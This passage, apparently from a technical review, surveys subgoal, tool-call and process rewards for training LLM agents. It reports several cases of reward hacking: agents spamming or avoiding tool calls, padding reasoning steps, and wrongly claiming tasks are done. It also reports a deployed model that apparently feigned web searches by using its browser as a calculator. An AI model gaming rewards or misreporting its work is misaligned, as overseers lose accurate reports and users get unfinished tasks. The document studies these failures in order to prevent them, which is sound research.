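- A per-turn reward scores a single action, for example whether the agent called a suitable tool with valid inputs.
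- A process reward model is a second neural network that scores each step, usually after training on steps that people or other models have marked as right or wrong.

All three serve as the subgoal reward b, though people no longer choose every subgoal by hand. Many of these methods also don't discount future rewards, so farming a repeatable reward is worthwhile however small the reward is.

### Tool calls made for the reward

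In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer chemistry questions using tools such as property calculators and database lookups. Each question comes with a reference chain of two to six tool calls, 3.15 on average. One reward they tested was based on the share of reference calls the agent made, with no deduction for other calls. Agents trained on it made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats, and in 97% of episodes they never gave an answer.

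The repeated calls earned nothing because the agent could get credit for each reference call only once, so this was not farming, though it looks similar. Extra calls carried no penalty, however, and a new one might match a reference call the agent had missed. Answering also earned nothing under this reward. The agents therefore satisfied the subgoals and left the task unfinished, and rewarding each subgoal only once did not prevent this.

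Dariani and colleagues stopped the excess calls by also counting precision, the share of the agent's calls that are in the reference chain. Recall is the share of the reference chain that the agent covers, and the F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that makes all three reference calls and 15 others has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 3/18, so its F1 score is 0.29. One version of the reward uses only the set of tool names, so repeating a correct tool doesn't change the score. Another version also compares the inputs and counts every call, so repeats lower the score.

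Agents can exploit partial credit for a single tool call in a similar way. *MATCH* (2026) points out that if a reward adds separate points for the tool and its inputs, an agent can earn points for correct inputs to the wrong tool. The paper's own reward gives credit for inputs only when the tool is right. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives about 0.33 for a call with the right name and wrong inputs, and about 0.66 for a well-formed call that fails to run. It averages these scores over all calls, so making more calls of the same quality doesn't raise the average. It also separately penalizes calls beyond a budget.

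A badly designed tool reward can also teach an agent to avoid tools. *S1-VL* (2026) trained a model to answer scientific questions about images, with tools for operations such as cropping. An early reward gave a perfect tool score to attempts with no tool calls. Calling a tool added a check the model could fail, so the model learned never to call one. After the designers added a bonus for calling at least one tool, the model kept using tools. Extra calls don't increase the bonus, but the agent can still earn it with one useless call.

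Limiting the bonus to correct answers helps only partly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, plus 0.1 if the agent called a tool. An agent that answers correctly 80% of the time without the tool then earns more by calling it, even if its accuracy drops to 73%, because 1.1 × 0.73 is slightly more than 0.8. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of this size on two models with a tool for zooming in on images. In Qwen2.5-VL, the bonus increased both the gains and the harm from tool calls. In Qwen3-VL, which already knew how to use the tool, it mainly shifted the balance between gains and harm.

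Rewarding only the final answer doesn't prevent needless tool calls either, because they don't lower the reward if the answer is still right. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) adds a penalty for each call that a second language model judges unnecessary, such as a web search for a math problem. It gives no reward for necessary calls, since that could encourage the agent to make more calls than it needs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), warns that answer-only rewards can also encourage models to guess or make up their reasoning.

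### A case from a deployed model

These examples come from training experiments where researchers knew the reward and in several cases changed it to see what happened. Evidence about commercial models is usually less direct, because outsiders can see the behavior but not the reward that produced it.

OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviors the company had found in an earlier model, GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI attributes this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, and this behavior made up most of GPT-5.1's deception after release.

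If OpenAI is right about the cause, this is the same kind of failure as when the robot arm flipped a Lego brick to earn its grasping reward. Browser use was supposed to indicate that the model had looked something up, but the model could use the browser without looking anything up. The explanation is plausible and comes from people who could inspect the training, but it doesn't come from a published experiment comparing models trained with and without the bug. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls related failures in research agents "tool-call hacking".

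### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

Process reward models allow a more direct form of farming, in which the lap in the farming condition is a single reasoning step. If each step earns its own score, every extra step with a positive score adds to the return, whether or not it helps solve the problem.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human-labeled steps of mathematical reasoning, then used it to train language models. They illustrate the problem with a nine-step response with a wrong answer. The first three steps contain only thoughts about how to approach the question, and score 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The six solution steps score 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32.

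Without discounting, a step's credit is its score plus all later scores. The three thinking steps get credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, so training makes them more likely even though the answer is wrong. All six solution steps get negative credit, including the two that scored well, because of the errors that follow them, so the model learns to think about the problem without solving it.

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, here −0.70, and later steps get zero. In practice, they use a smoother version that gives low scores more weight. This version makes every step in the example less likely and lowers the probability of the first wrong step the most. The next table compares the sum and the minimum for this response and some hypothetical variants.

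| Response | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| All nine steps, wrong answer | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| The three thinking steps alone | 2.71 | 0.75 |
| A correct solution in nine steps, each scoring 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| The same solution with nine unnecessary steps, each scoring 0.9 | 16.2 | 0.9 |

Padding a correct solution doubles its return if the step scores are summed, but adds nothing if the return is the minimum score. However, adding a step can never raise the minimum, so a model that often makes mistakes may earn more by writing less. With the scores in the table, three thinking steps earn a certain 0.75. A full attempt that earns 0.9 when right and −0.70 when wrong has a higher average return only if the model is right more than about 91% of the time. Giving an extra 1 for a correct final answer would lower this threshold to about 56%.

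Cheng and colleagues did see models exploit short responses. Besides thinking without solving, the models gave responses with only one step or none. Cheng and colleagues dealt with the one-step responses by changing how the method compares an attempt with the rest of its group. The minimum therefore removes the incentive to add steps, but other parts of the training method have to keep the model from leaving them out.

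The experiments compared both methods on three language models. With the sum, training collapsed at the start. With the minimum, models trained on process rewards alone did about as well as models trained on checked final answers, in about 30% as many training steps. The strongest base model did best when trained on process rewards combined with a 10% share of checked answers. It scored 82.5% on AMC23, a set of competition problems, and averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks. The models solved these math problems in a single response, so the experiments don't test agents that use tools over many turns.

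Checking answers also failed in some runs. The checker accepted long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without process rewards

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, learned largely from rewards for correct final answers. Its developers listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons:

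- It is hard to define a single step in reasoning of a general kind.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- A learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the training process.

The developers granted that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but concluded that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was limited compared with the extra computation.

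The results in *Stop Summation* fit the distinction between ranking and training. When the process reward model picked the best of 1,024 answers to each problem on the MATH benchmark, 62.6% of its picks were correct, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer. Yet training collapsed when Cheng and colleagues used the sum of its scores as the reward. Training keeps changing the language model in whatever way raises the score, so the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which it has no chance to do when the reward model only ranks its answers.

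Cheng and colleagues' success with the minimum suggests that hacking depends partly on how designers combine the scores, and may not be inevitable. But their result doesn't answer the objections about defining and labeling steps, since they relied on a large set of human labels for a subject where steps are fairly clear. Two methods from 2026 address those objections more directly, by having a stronger model set the milestones or by inferring them from the agent's own attempts.

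### Milestones set by another model

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) used a method called MiRA to train agents to carry out tasks on websites. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-pro, divides the task into four milestones based on its description and the first page. If the task is to create a public project and add three members, the milestones are opening the new-project page, entering the name and making the project public, creating it, and adding the members. Gemini-2.5-pro also checks which milestones the agent has reached, and a separate model judges whether the agent has completed the task.

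MiRA doesn't give a fixed reward for each milestone. It uses the milestones in successful attempts to label every step with a progress score between 0 and 1. If an agent reaches the first of three milestones at step 2 and the second at step 4, the progress score is about 0.33 at step 2, 0.5 at step 3 and 0.67 at step 4. After that it rises evenly to 1 at the end of the attempt. A neural network learns to predict these scores, and the agent's reward becomes

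r + α · [P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, P is the predicted progress, and α sets the size of the extra reward.

As with potential-based shaping, an agent can't gain extra reward by repeating a milestone. But the formula leaves out the discount factor, and P doesn't return to zero when an attempt ends. An agent that reaches every milestone and then fails can therefore keep a reward of up to α. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't meet the conditions for the guarantee, but write that it doesn't bias the best policy away from completing the task.

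As further safeguards, the network that predicts task success learns only from final outcomes, and the progress network learns only from successful attempts, so that its scores follow paths that led to success. However, this means the progress network gets no examples of dead ends that look like progress.

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma3-12B with MiRA and tested it on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, which cover a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and the shop's administration pages.

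| Training of Gemma3-12B | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Imitating successful examples | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then WebRL (reinforcement learning without milestones) | 35.1% |
| Imitation, then MiRA | 43.0% |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from imitation. MiRA without its progress network also reached about 35%, so the milestones account for roughly eight percentage points, or 13 tasks. The gain was uneven, and on the map tasks MiRA did no better than WebRL.

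The size of the progress reward, α, made a big difference. On a validation set, agents completed 30.9% of tasks with no progress reward (α = 0), 36.4% with α = 0.3 and 25.5% with α = 0.8, so too large a reward was worse than none. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent having "overfit to auxiliary subgoal progress".

A rough calculation shows how the progress reward could dominate. MiRA uses a discount factor of 0.9 per action. Suppose a task takes 20 actions and progress rises evenly. At the start, the final reward of 1 is discounted to about 0.14, while the discounted progress rewards add up to about 0.13 with α = 0.3 and about 0.35 with α = 0.8. Completing the task is still the best plan if the agent can do it, because finishing gives up no progress reward. But with α = 0.8, errors in the progress network could easily outweigh the signal from success.

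The trained agents also made different mistakes. MiRA's agent got stuck partway in about 21% of attempts, down from about 33% after imitation alone, but the share in which it stopped and wrongly reported being done rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency in all their trained agents, so it probably doesn't come from the milestones. They attribute it to the reward for ending successfully and to a judge that often checked whether the agent had reached the right page but not whether its answer was right.

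### Milestones inferred from successful attempts

*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) chooses milestones without a second model. It builds on GraphGPO, which combines all attempts at a task into one map of states and gives each action more credit the closer it brings the agent to success. But distance alone often can't separate a good action from a bad one. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, 54.4% of pairs of actions taken from the same state got equal credit. In WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, 72.7% did.

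MileGPO treats every state on a successful attempt, apart from the last, as a possible milestone. It also looks for traps, which are states that appear only in failed attempts and do so repeatedly. It then scores each possible milestone by adding up three things:

- how far the success rate of attempts that visit the state exceeds the group's overall success rate, or zero if it doesn't;
- the share of successful attempts that visit the state;
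- a quarter of a measure of how well connected the state is to others.

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed. Ignoring connections, a state that appears in three successes and one failure scores 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, while a state that appears in one success and three failures scores 0.25. But a starting room that all eight attempts pass through also scores 1, because every success visits it, even though being there doesn't indicate progress.

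MileGPO also checks whether the actions that lead into each possible milestone bring the agent closer to success, and whether they succeed more often than other actions from the same state. In ALFWorld, it discards any milestone without evidence of local progress. In WebShop, it halves the weight of such milestones, unless at least half of the successful attempts visit them or the comparison with other actions supports them.

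Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with and without these checks. The ALFWorld results are for tasks unlike those in training.

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, without milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| All milestones credited alike | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Milestones weighted by score | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% |

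Rewarding every possible milestone equally gave slightly worse results than using no milestones. Successful attempts include useless steps as well as useful ones, so rewarding them all adds noise.

The differences are small, however. The ALFWorld test has 134 tasks, so full MileGPO completed about four more than GraphGPO. In WebShop, the gap between GraphGPO and equally credited milestones is within the variation between test runs. Qian and colleagues also trained each method only once, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between training runs. GraphGPO's developers had reported a WebShop score of 78.65% for it, about the same as MileGPO's.

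MileGPO rewards movement toward a milestone but doesn't penalize movement away from it, the same flaw that let the bicycle agent earn reward by riding in circles. Qian and colleagues say that their rule is not potential-based shaping. But MileGPO uses the milestone reward for each action only to compare that action with others from the same state, rather than adding up these rewards over an attempt. An action that moves away from a milestone therefore gets no credit for a later move back toward it, so the agent has no reason to go in circles.

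### Do prescribed steps exclude better methods?

These rewards don make any action impossible, so agents can still skip milestones, which they couldn't do in a fixed hierarchy. Wang and colleagues found that only 60% of the successful attempts they examined completed every milestone. In the other 40%, the agent had apparently found a route that Gemini-2.5-pro hadn't planned, though the checker may also have missed some milestones. About 21% of the attempts that completed every milestone still failed the task.

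These attempts came from an agent trained with MiRA, so the milestone rewards evidently didn't force it to follow the planned route. Some of the milestones were also easy to avoid. To like all of a user's posts in one forum section, the agent was supposed to open that section and search for the user, but the paper includes an example that uses the user's profile page instead. For a shopping-site task about game controllers, the first milestone was a search on Wikipedia. The agent can complete tasks like these without reaching the milestones, but it then gets less guidance.

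MileGPO finds milestones only on successful attempts, so it can't identify a route that no attempt has taken. It also gives higher scores to states that many successful attempts share, which favors the usual route over a rare shortcut. But its credit for distance favors the shortcut, because each extra step to success divides that credit by five. Qian and colleagues don't test which effect is stronger when an agent discovers a shortcut late in training.

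A reward for matching reference tool calls is more restrictive, because a different chain of calls loses points even if it gives the right answer. Dariani and colleagues compared their final model with an earlier system that searched through many possible chains. With Llama, the new model matched the reference tools better, with an F1 score of 95.9% compared with at most 92.5% for the earlier system. But it answered only 64.0% of the questions correctly, while the best version of the earlier system answered 72.3%. With Qwen, the new model was slightly ahead on both measures. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute Llama's lower accuracy to the reward, but the result shows that better agreement with the reference steps doesn't guarantee more correct answers.

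Success rates also don't show how many unnecessary steps an agent took. Qian and colleagues print a successful WebShop attempt from early in training in which the agent took 28 actions to buy a shirt when six would have been enough. Most of the extra clicks didn't change the page. The attempt still counts as a full success, so a benchmark that records only success would not show whether a milestone reward had made such detours more common.
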